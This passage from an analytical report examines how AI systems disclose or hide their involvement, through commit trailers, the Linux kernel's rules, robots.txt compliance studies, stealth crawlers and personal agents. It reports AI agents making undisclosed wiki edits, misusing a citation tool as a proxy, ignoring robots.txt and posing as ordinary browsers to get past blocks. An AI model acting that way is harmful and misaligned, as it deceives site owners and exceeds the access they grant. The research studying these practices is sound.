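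In the largest reported case, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, said in October 2026 that it had found edits by agents it believed OpenAI operated. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents had neither the disclosure nor the approval that Wikipedia requires, and that in some edits they tried to use a citation tool as a proxy to fetch data from other sites. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) adds that none of the edits appeared on pages visible to general readers and that almost all were tests. The policy's exemption for test edits might have covered a few of them, but hardly the misuse of the citation tool. The Foundation asked AI companies to at least make their systems easy for site owners to identify.

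### Credit lines in commits

Programmers mostly share code through Git, a program that records the history of a project as a series of commits. Each commit contains a change to the files, an author's name and a message describing the change. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting such projects, a contributor usually bundles commits into a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to merge them. The self-declaration sits in a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message with a name, a colon and a value. An invented example:

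```text
Fix tide times after midnight

The table repeated the last entry of the previous day.

Co-authored-by: Claude <agent@mail.example>
```

GitHub introduced support for "Co-authored-by" lines so that several people could share credit for a commit, and coding agents now use them too. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), agents are less commonly listed as the commit's author, and some add a further line such as "Generated by: Claude". Agents often write the commit message themselves and run Git commands as a person would, and their spelling of "Co-authored-by" varies. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) therefore ignored capitalization when it searched for commits by Claude, Cursor and Copilot.

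Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" trailer to commits by default, though users can turn it off in the settings. OpenAI's Codex leaves commits under the developer's own GitHub login. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that fewer than 2% of Codex commits carried any marker, because Codex identifies itself only at the pull request level. A trailer is ordinary text, so the developer can delete it before anyone else sees it. Git doesn't check trailers either, so a developer could credit Claude with work it had no part in.

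The trailer applies to a single commit, so it avoids the problem with Mastodon's flag, which covers everything an account posts. Once added, it also stays in the commit message when someone copies the whole project to another server.

AI credit lines in commits are usually put at risk when developers tidy up the history. Many projects squash a pull request, combining its commits into one before merging. Suppose a pull request has three commits, two with a trailer crediting Claude and one that a person wrote alone. Whoever squashes them can edit the combined message. If they delete the trailers, the combined commit looks entirely human, and if they keep one, the person's own work appears to have an AI co-author. The share of commits that declare AI help would be 67% before the squash and either 0% or 100% after it. Git's "fixup" command, which folds one commit into another, discards the folded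 commit's message, including any trailer, unless the user asks to keep it, so a developer can lose the declaration without intending to hide anything.

### Counting the declared commits

Because trailers are machine-readable, researchers can search for them across millions of projects. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7,786,771 commits with the Claude trailer, by 185,517 distinct authors, over a 13-month window that began with Claude Code's release in 2025. The researchers dropped 1.6 million commits, about a fifth, that had the trailer but no GitHub login linking them to the author's account. Most of these came from bots or were by-products of squashing.

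The count of nearly eight million covers only one product's declarations. It doesn't measure AI's share of all commits on GitHub, and it leaves out commits by Claude users who turned the trailer off. The same method would detect very little of Codex's work. *Who Finishes the Job?*, which classified the commits on merged pull requests as the work of agents, other automation or people, had to exclude Codex from that part of its analysis. For the remaining agents, it calls its figures a conservative lower bound because it counts any commit without a marker or an agent's login as human.

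To learn how far such a count falls short, one needs a project where the true share is known. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) provides one. In this project, AI agents translated a proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Language models generated all 2,778 commits, and the researchers audited how many of them showed it:

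| How the commit appears | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under an account named after an agent | 464 | 16.7% |
| Under a person's account, with an agent trailer | 324 | 11.7% |
| Under a person's account, with no trailer | 1,990 | 71.6% |

A researcher relying on these traces would have put AI's share at 28.4% when it was 100%. The undercount arose because, in the project's early phase, the agents ran on developers' own machines and committed under whatever name Git had stored there. The team set up agent accounts and trailers only later. One unusual project doesn't justify multiplying other counts by 3.5, but the audit shows that default settings alone can leave most of an honest team's automation undeclared.

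The missing declarations also distort comparisons. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* labels every commit without a trace of an agent as "non-agent", so undeclared AI work ends up in the group meant to represent people. If AI and human code differ, this will tend to make the difference look smaller than it is. The training data for Zia and colleagues' Mastodon bot detector had the same problem. A better count would have to start with detecting agents' commits that carry no signature, which Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) address in *Agent or Human?*.

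### The Linux kernel's rule

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a closely watched disclosure rule. The It's FOSS article *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 maintainers' summit, where the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a written consensus. The maintainers agreed that a human must answer for every patch and that contributors should disclose their use of tools. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. The document shipped with Linux 7.0.

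The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* separates credit from responsibility. A contribution made with AI should carry an "Assisted-by" trailer. Every patch also needs a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the submitter has the right to contribute the code under the project's licence (the Developer Certificate of Origin). AI agents must not add that line. The human who adds it must review all the generated code and take full responsibility for it. A missing "Assisted-by" is therefore less damaging, because the maintainers still know whom to hold to account.

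The Linux kernel's first version of the rule asked for the trailer to include the agent's name and the model version, as in "Claude:claude-3-opus". In July 2026 the developer Christian Brauner proposed replacing both with "LLM", and the kernel adopted the change. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, argued that the longer form gave software companies "free advertising" and added little or no useful information. The complaint has some merit, but the model's name would have been useful if one version turned out to make a characteristic mistake, since maintainers could then have searched for its commits.

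Ryabitsev (2026), in *Re*, suggested stating how the developer had used the AI, as in "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". This would help a reviewer more than a brand name, because AI-written tests need different checks from AI-written code. Another patch, in the records of the kernel's testing system syzbot, would have deleted the attribution section, but the section was still there in August 2026.

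### What a ban does to honesty

Other projects refuse AI contributions. The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, voted to ban them in April 2024. In June 2025, QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, adopted a policy of declining any contribution believed to contain AI-generated code. QEMU uses the same Developer Certificate of Origin as the kernel, but the project holds that contributors cannot credibly certify their right to submit AI output because its copyright status is unsettled.

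Under the kernel's rule, a contributor who declares AI use faces some extra scrutiny at most. Under a ban, B is zero and C is the value of the whole contribution, because a truthful trailer gets it rejected. Contributors who have used AI can obey the ban and not submit, or they can delete the trailer and submit anyway. Those who still declare AI use will mostly be people who hadn't read the rules and left their agent's default setting on. If maintainers enforce the ban mainly by looking for trailers, contributors will learn to turn them off, and maintainers will then be unable to tell from the commits whether the ban is working.

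A ban still keeps out AI code from people who follow the rules, and it lets a maintainer close a suspicious pull request without arguing over its merits. QEMU's legal concern would also remain even if all its contributors were honest. But a project that bans AI code should expect to learn less about the AI code it receives.

A disclosure rule also has limits. In April 2026, contributors to the website of OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, discussed how to handle pull requests that people had generated with AI and almost no effort. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, Norman (2026) doubted that a written policy would reach these people, since documents "only help those willing to be helped". Norman had considered being stricter with submissions that failed the project's automated tests, but then checked the data and found that most of the AI submissions passed.

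Whether declaring AI authorship puts a contributor at a disadvantage depends on how maintainers treat changes they know to be AI-made. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering 3.0*, gathered more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents and found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. Maintainers may have judged the agents' work more harshly because they knew it was AI-made, but the work may also have been worse, or people may have given the agents different jobs. The pull requests counted as human presumably include some undeclared AI work too. To isolate the effect of the declaration, researchers would have to show maintainers the same change with and without the credit line, as experiments on AI disclosure do with other kinds of work.

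## robots.txt and the names crawlers give themselves

Open-source maintainers can inspect a contribution before accepting it, but a web server has to accept or refuse a request for a page almost at once. The plainest clue to who sent the request is the name the requesting program gives itself. Website owners rely on that name in robots.txt, a file where they list the parts of a site that crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, should leave alone.

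### How the file works

Martijn Koster, a webmaster, came up with the file in 1994 after crawlers had overwhelmed his site, according to *The case for the robots exclusion protocol*. Search engines adopted the idea, and it remained an informal standard until the IETF published it as RFC 9309 in 2022. An invented example:

```text
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
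Disallow: /archive/
```

GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, may not fetch anything from this site, while Googlebot may fetch everything. The asterisk stands for every crawler the file doesn't name, and those crawlers may fetch anything outside the archive.

A program that requests a web page normally sends a user-agent string, the text in which it names itself. A crawler called ExampleBot might send "Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; ExampleBot/0.1)". Before it fetches any pages, it should download robots.txt and follow the rules addressed to ExampleBot or, if there are none, those under the asterisk. It should download the file again at least once a day.

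The protocol works only if the operator voluntarily gives the crawler its true name and programs it to obey the rules for that name. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advises anyone who needs to control access to use a real security measure, such as a login. The protocol cannot stop GPTBot from fetching disallowed pages or calling itself Googlebot. The file can also help an intruder, since it publishes the paths that the owner wants crawlers to avoid.

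A crawler's name can also indicate its purpose. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for its search index and ChatGPT-User for fetching pages to answer a user's question, so a site can refuse one and admit another. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended among the robots.txt names that belong to no crawler. A site owner can write rules for these two names to refuse AI training, but no crawler visits under either name, so the site's logs cannot show whether Google or Apple honoured the refusal.

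*AI Bots and Robots.txt* (2025) found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had robots.txt rules for GPTBot by July 2025. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by Zyte, which sells scraping tools, found that 12.7% of sites named AI crawlers to refuse them and another 27.2% refused all bots. But of the 203 professional artists surveyed by Liu and colleagues, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. PPC Land reports a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

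### Stricter rules at Duke

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of whether crawlers obey robots.txt. The Duke University team logged 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days in early 2025 and identified 130 self-declared bots. They also changed the robots.txt file on one busy site every two weeks.

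The original file disallowed only three paths. The first replacement specified a 30-second delay between requests for every crawler. Many sites use this instruction, although RFC 9309 doesn't include it. The next version allowed crawlers to fetch only pages under /page-data/, and the last disallowed every page. At the institution's request, eight crawlers, including Googlebot and Microsoft's bingbot, kept their normal access under the last two versions.

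The researchers scored each bot from 0 to 1 on each rule and averaged the scores, giving more weight to bots that made more requests.

| Rule | How the ratio is computed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second delay | Gaps of at least 30 seconds ÷ all gaps between requests | 0.618 |
| One path only | Requests for robots.txt or /page-data/ ÷ all requests | 0.314 |
| Full ban | Requests for robots.txt ÷ all requests | 0.261 |

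Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply as the rules get stricter. But the bots differed from one another far more than these averages suggest:

| Bot (operator) | Promised to obey? | Delay | One path | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 0.973 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
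| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 0.841 | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| BrightEdge (BrightEdge) | Yes | 1.000 | 0.284 | 0.000 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| HeadlessChrome (open source) | Unknown | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |

Across all three rules, the crawlers that search-marketing firms use scored highest, at 0.704, followed by AI assistants at 0.665. Headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are popular with scrapers, scored lowest, at 0.153. Crawlers' behavior did not always match their operators' promises. BrightEdge promises to respect robots.txt, but under the ban its crawler never limited itself to fetching that file.

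Liu and colleagues had run a smaller test on their own sites. Of the eight AI crawlers whose behaviour they could judge, all but Bytespider obeyed robots.txt. The two studies agree except on Applebot, which obeyed in the smaller test but scored 0.043 under Duke's ban. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows Googlebot's rules if a file has rules for Googlebot but none for Applebot. Duke's file gave Googlebot nearly free access, so Applebot may have been following that policy, although RFC 9309 would have had it follow the rules under the asterisk.

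### What the ratios can misread

Each ratio in the Duke study can mislead in a different way. A bot that makes requests at 0, 10, 50 and 100 seconds scores 0.67 for the delay, because two of the three gaps last at least 30 seconds. A bot that was always slow scores well without having changed its behavior, and the researchers gave a perfect score to any visitor that made a single request. They also measured the gaps separately for each internet address, so a scraper that spread thousands of requests over thousands of addresses would appear to comply fully with the delay.

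The ratio for the ban tends to err in the opposite direction. A bot that never requests robots.txt scores 0 however many pages it fetches. The researchers also excluded bots with fewer than five requests under any version of the file, so the results omit a bot that reads the ban once and then stays away for two weeks.

Weighting by requests makes this worse because a bot that obeys a ban makes fewer requests. If one crawler checks the file 14 times and fetches no pages, while another fetches 986 pages without checking, half the crawlers obeyed but the weighted average is 0.014. The averages may also include the eight exempt crawlers, which had permission to fetch pages. Search engine crawlers averaged 0.186 under the ban, but four of the five the paper lists individually scored above 0.9.

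The change in each bot's behaviour from the original file to the stricter one is a better guide. The paper's appendix gives these comparisons for 27 bots. Only six waited significantly more often when the file set a delay, while 12 moved significantly towards compliance under the one-path rule and 12 under the ban. The high average for the delay is therefore largely due to bots that were slow anyway. The conclusion that stricter rules meet with less compliance describes the traffic a site receives, but it is less reliable as a description of how individual bots react.

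Some bots could not have reacted because they never requested robots.txt. This was true of 9 of 34 bots in the delay test and 15 of 47 in each of the other two tests. Kim and colleagues then studied three other sites, whose files stayed the same, to see how regularly bots checked them. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once in every week. That figure probably overstates how many neglect the file, because a bot that visited once a fortnight would fail this test even if it read the file every time. Still, a site owner can't count on every crawler seeing a new ban within a day.

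All of this also depends on crawlers giving their true names. Known bots accounted for 42% of the visits that the researchers logged across the 36 sites. The rest came from people and undeclared automation, and the researchers could not score a scraper that calls itself Chrome. In the condition B + qF > C, the cost C of giving a true name includes losing access to every page on every site that refuses that name, so an operator who intends to ignore the rules gains little by declaring it.

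### Borrowed names

A scraper can gain even more by using another crawler's name. One that calls itself Googlebot can get the access sites give Google, and Google may get the blame when the scraper ignores robots.txt.

To look for spoofing, Kim and colleagues compared each bot's name with the network its requests came from. Google's own network, for instance, sent 99.62% of the requests in Googlebot's name. When one network sent more than 90% of a bot's traffic, they treated requests from any other network as suspect. They flagged 18 bots this way. The suspect requests included 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 (0.4%) and 381 of the 15,132 (2.5%) from Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu.

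These numbers are too small to explain much of the disobedience. They are probably too low, because the university filtered out some impostors by checking addresses before the researchers saw the traffic. But the method also raises false alarms. One of the networks it flagged for AhrefsBot, the crawler of the marketing firm Ahrefs, was registered in Ahrefs' own name.

A site can check a crawler's claimed name more reliably if the operator publishes the addresses its crawler uses. Liu and colleagues reported that Amazon, Apple and OpenAI did so, but Anthropic and Perplexity did not at the time. An operator can also sign its crawler's requests cryptographically, which doesn't tie the crawler to fixed addresses. Either check can reveal that a visitor is falsely claiming to be Googlebot, but not who the visitor is.

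### Which crawlers feed the chatbots

A site owner who bans an AI company's crawler may expect its chatbot to lose access to the site. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, tested which crawlers supply the information in chatbots' answers. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and left ten blanks in the text of each. The server filled the blanks with different facts for each combination of user-agent string and network, so one crawler might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles.

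After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about these people and companies. If a chatbot answered that Alice came from Los Angeles, the second crawler had probably supplied the page. To guard against lucky guesses, the researchers ignored any crawler linked to a chatbot by only one fact from one site. They estimated the odds of two facts matching by chance at about one in a million.

Eighteen chatbots gave usable answers. Several repeated facts that the server had shown to openly declared crawlers; ChatGPT, for example, repeated facts shown to OAI-SearchBot. But six, including xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen, repeated facts that the server had shown only to visitors identifying themselves as ordinary browsers. Moonshot's Kimi seemed to rotate through a long list of browser names, none of which would have matched a robots.txt rule addressed to Kimi.

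Ten of the chatbots drew on the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, and in most of these cases the chatbot and the search engine belonged to different companies. Claude's use of Brave was public knowledge, but Perplexity's and Qwen's use of content from Googlebot was not. The requests came from the search engines' own networks, so the researchers ruled out spoofing and concluded that the chatbots were reading search results.

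In these cases every crawler may have given its true name and obeyed robots.txt. A site that bans ClaudeBot but admits Brave's crawler can still turn up in Claude's answers, because the search engine passes on the site's content without the ban. To prevent this, the site's owner might have to leave the search engine altogether, which few businesses could afford.

The researchers then took ten of the sites offline and put a full robots.txt ban on the other ten. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped for both groups and resumed when the sites reopened.

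This is weaker evidence against robots.txt than it may seem, because crawlers had two months to copy the pages before the ban. The file governs what a crawler fetches, and RFC 9309 doesn't require anyone to delete earlier copies. The chatbots that kept describing sites that no longer existed must have been using stored copies, and they could have done the same for the sites that banned crawlers without breaking any rule. The researchers would have had to impose the ban before the first crawler arrived to test whether it works, and they leave that for future work.

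IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova look more suspicious. They returned nothing from the offline sites but did return content from the sites whose robots.txt banned crawlers, as one would expect of systems that fetch pages live and ignore robots.txt. Seiden and colleagues note that more crawlers showed up under the ban than when sites were offline, but caution that this doesn't prove a violation, since other differences could explain it.

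### Fetches made for a user

Some AI companies now say that they may not follow robots.txt when a user asks for a page. When a person asks ChatGPT about a page and the system loads it, the request comes from ChatGPT-User. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits because a user initiates them, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports. Perplexity says that its equivalent, Perplexity-User, generally ignores robots.txt for the same reason. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect it, including Claude-User, which fetches pages for people using Claude.

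OpenAI's position is fairly new. ChatGPT-User had a perfect compliance score under Duke's ban in early 2025, but that December OpenAI removed the promise that it would comply from its documentation, according to PPC Land. In March 2026 Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers, which Google also says generally ignore robots.txt.

The case for the exception is that a person may open a page in a browser without consulting robots.txt, so a program that opens the page at that person's request should not have to consult it either. RFC 9309 can be read to allow this. It defines crawlers as automated clients, but its example is a search engine following links from page to page, which is very different from loading one page on request.

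Publishers can reasonably reply that a browser shows the reader the page with its advertisements, while a chatbot may pass on the content without sending the publisher a visitor. One question can also trigger many fetches. And if the chatbot's operator keeps a copy to answer other people's questions, the fetch starts to resemble crawling. A sensible rule would exempt a fetch only if the operator uses the page for that one request and then discards it, but a website cannot check what happens to a page after sending it.

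Under the exception, ChatGPT-User still identifies itself, so a site can refuse its requests at the server. Its fetches of disallowed pages can therefore also be counted, which makes OpenAI look worse in published statistics. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, is the main source of figures on such fetches. As Search Engine Journal reports them, about 15% of identified AI page-fetchers reached addresses that European sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named them.

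TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even when the operator has said it doesn't consider itself bound by robots.txt. It can attribute requests only to bots it can identify, so a fetcher posing as Chrome doesn't add to the total. A new agent that few sites have named in robots.txt will also look more compliant than it is. For example, only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

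TollBit also has a commercial interest, since it sells publishers tools for monitoring bots and charging them for access. Its logs are still useful, but its definitions need close reading. An earlier edition, TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from an earlier rate of 3.3%. The 15% figure for 2026 covers only page-fetchers on European sites, so it doesn't show that the rise has levelled off.

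### Cloudflare against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, accused Perplexity of getting around robots.txt with undeclared crawlers. Cloudflare had registered new domains, kept them out of search engines and banned all bots in their robots.txt files. It then asked Perplexity's answer engine about the sites and received detailed descriptions of their contents.

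Cloudflare said it tested Perplexity and found that it first sent its declared crawlers and, when a site blocked them, sent others that posed as Chrome on a Mac and used changing IP addresses and networks. Cloudflare estimated this hidden traffic at three to six million requests a day and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. It said that ChatGPT-User, in the same test, read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

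Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic. It said that the millions of requests came from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers remotely for many customers, and that Perplexity's own use of the service came to fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that its assistant is not a crawler in the ordinary sense, because it fetches pages only when a user has asked a question.

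The two accounts are less contradictory than they seem. Perplexity may well be right about the volume, since Cloudflare could not easily tell one BrowserBase customer from another. But that doesn't explain how the content of the test sites reached Perplexity's answers. The sites were new and unindexed, so stored copies, which complicate the Duke experiment, are an unlikely explanation. Nor does fetching a page to answer a user's question explain why the fetcher should omit its own name. A remotely controlled copy of Chrome that identifies itself as Chrome names the software correctly but conceals who operates it. The same problem arises in Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent.

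Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, has since relied less on crawlers' cooperation. PPC Land reports that since 15 September 2026 it has by default blocked training crawlers and agents such as ChatGPT-User, but not search crawlers, from pages with advertisements on newly added domains. Declared bots can no longer ignore the site owner's wishes on those pages. But if Cloudflare recognises declared bots more easily than disguised ones, the policy also gives bots more reason to disguise themselves.

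### The file in court and in legislation

American courts have given robots.txt little legal force of its own. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York, Sidney Stein, dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. The Act forbids people to circumvent technology that effectively controls access to a work. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. The ruling did not resolve Ziff Davis's claim of copyright infringement.

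A Pennsylvania court had reached a different result in 2007, in *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding*, accepting that robots.txt could count as an access control. But in that case the file blocked access only because the Internet Archive had set up its own servers to read it and withhold the archived pages.

Courts have also disagreed about whether failing to refuse copying amounts to permitting it. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada court held that an author had in effect given Google permission to show stored copies of his pages, because he knew how to refuse and chose not to. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a New York court declined to treat the absence of a robots.txt restriction as a licence to copy news articles. The second approach is fairer to people like the artists in Liu and colleagues' survey, most of whom didn't know that they could refuse.

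European law gives a machine-readable refusal much more weight. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for computer analysis, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved this use. The directive gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to reserve it for online content. A robots.txt rule can therefore make otherwise lawful copying an infringement. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer who relied on a ban written in ordinary language in a website's terms, because it did not consider such a ban machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the copying took place. The EU's 2025 code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI models commits its signatories to follow robots.txt.

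The file is still an awkward way to reserve rights. The website's owner controls it, so a photographer whose picture appears on someone else's site has no say in its rules. It also works by crawler name, so owners who want to refuse a particular use of their content have to guess which names to list.

The *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), a State Senate bill, would require any crawler on a news site to send a "valid and accurate user-agent string" that identifies the software, its version and the company behind it. The operator would also have to disclose every way it could use the content. An operator that fails to do so and harms the site could face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The bill doesn't require crawlers to obey robots.txt.

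Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026), in *Web Scraping Digest*, doubt that all of this would fit in a user-agent string. The bill seems to allow for that, since it lets the operator disclose the purposes in any format the news publisher can access. The legislature passed the bill in June 2026, and it was still awaiting the governor's signature in October.

A broader federal bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, reached the House of Representatives in July and later gained a Senate version. It would ban undeclared bots that are likely to burden a site technically or commercially. It would also ban any deliberate attempt to pass a bot off as human for use with generative AI, according to the text quoted in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026). Fines could reach $53,000 per violation, according to *300 publishers take their fight against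 AI stealth bots to Congress* (Stan, 2026). For an undeclared scraper, F in the earlier condition is now often zero, and the bills would raise it.

Some undeclared automation serves the public, however. Bailey and Vartanian (2026), in *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots*, cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that used scraping to analyse more than 31,000 financial disclosures by federal officials. Brown adds that a journalist may need to investigate a website without alerting its owner. Daly and Noble (2026), in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, also oppose the bill, on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. These objections have more force against a rule that covers every bot than against one limited to large commercial crawlers, whose operators have no sources to protect and can be found by a regulator.

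### The IETF's AI preferences

The IETF set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025 to let sites refuse particular uses of their content. Its drafts from that year define a vocabulary of uses, such as training an AI model, and two ways to attach a preference to content. A site could add a line to robots.txt, for example "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", or send the same statement in a header with each page. The site's owner would no longer need to know the name of every AI company's crawler.

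Seiden and colleagues still described the work as in progress in 2026. They ask how a preference can stay with content that passes through several companies, and how anyone can verify or enforce it. A header accompanies the page only as far as the crawler that fetches it. For the refusal to reach Claude through Brave, Brave would have to store it with the page and pass it on, and Anthropic would have to act on it. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare has proposed a similar scheme in the other direction, in which an intermediary fetching pages for an AI company would name that company in its request and state how the content will be used. Both schemes would carry more information than robots.txt does, but would still depend on operators and relays to report it truthfully.

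## AI agents that browse, buy and write for a user

A crawler collects pages for the company that runs it, whereas a personal AI agent works for one of the company's customers, which makes it harder to say who is visiting a website or writing an email. OpenAI's dots are a current example. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes them as assistants that complete tasks proactively, and reports that OpenAI extended them to a cheaper subscription tier in December 2026. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, within limits the user sets.

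### Whose act is it?

Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, retells a story from the launch of Dots about an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot detected the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. The tester may not have chosen any of the invoice's wording, but he was owed the money and made the decision to send the invoice.

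A ChatGPT dot reads its user's connected apps in the background and looks for work that nobody has requested. Since 2 December it can also log in to websites with the user's saved passwords (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). The user approves the login, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so the user may not know about a click it makes an hour later. These features count against OpenAI's description of a dot as "an extension of you". Under that description, the user would be the only author of an invoice the dot writes and would have nothing to declare, just as nobody declares a spell-checker.

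It helps to separate who is responsible for a message from who composed it, as the Linux kernel's rule does for code. The user is normally responsible for an order or email that an agent sends on their instructions, but who composed it varies. A shop selling batteries mostly needs to know who will pay, while someone who receives an apology may care a great deal whether the sender wrote it.

OpenAI and the user also share the role of operator. OpenAI controls how a dot's browser identifies itself to a web server, and the user can decide whether an email mentions the dot, so neither can make both declarations alone.

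A reasonable test for a label is whether the reader would otherwise wrongly assume that a person had looked at the text. A reply that a dot sends overnight, unread by its user, therefore needs a label, while the tester's invoice doesn't, because he looked at it, as the publication would assume. Websites have a claim to a declaration in more cases, because they plan their capacity and earn their advertising income on the assumption that visitors are people. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a Cloudflare paper that makes this point about Dots and Meta's agent, Muse. Agents don't tire, and they can do many things at once. The declaration also has to come with the request, because there is no conversation in which a web server could ask whether a visitor is an AI.

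### What agents disclose by default

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys what developers say publicly about 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates found with the help of language models. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task independently, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change something outside the chat, and handle vague instructions on varied tasks. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming, and to show some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

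The 30 agents that qualified by the end of 2025 were 12 chat applications, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and a colleague checked every entry. They relied on public documents and some demonstrations, and ran no experiments on how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

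| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Supports watermarking of the media it generates | 3 |
| Publishes a stable user-agent string and address ranges | 7 |
| Uses a Chrome-like user-agent string and a residential or local address | 6 |
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 |

Staufer and colleagues conclude that most agents do not disclose their AI nature to users or third parties by default. Their count of 21 agents supports a weaker claim, because it records missing documentation, and an agent may disclose more than is documented. The other nine had some documented disclosure behaviour but did not necessarily disclose by default, so the documents support a count of at most nine that do.

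The six agents that resemble human visitors also differ in whether the resemblance is deliberate. A browser agent running on someone's laptop uses that person's home internet address, and if it is built on Chrome's code, there is a technical reason for it to identify itself as Chrome. This misleads a website even if nobody planned it. Browser Use, by contrast, markets its agent's ability to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

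Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent. The customer knows who will receive the agent's messages, which the platform often doesn't. But the researchers point out that the customer may not know that anyone expects disclosure, or may have no incentive to provide it.

### How an agent signs its requests

The single agent in the table's last row, ChatGPT Agent, used the technique behind Web Bot Auth, a protocol that lets a website check which service sent a request. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft of the protocol. The protocol relies on a private key that makes signatures and a public key that can only check them.

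1. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent signs a short text containing at least the name of the site it is visiting, the address where its operator publishes keys, and the times at which the signature starts and expires.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with a list of what it signed and the address of the public key.
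4. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. It then decides what to do with the request.

A signed request from an invented agent might look like this, with the key's name and the signature shortened:

```text
GET /tide-tables HTTP/1.1
Host: harbour.example
Signature-Agent: a="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: a=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="a");
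  created=1796428800; expires=1796429100;
  keyid="k7Qx..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: a=:mB3v...:
```

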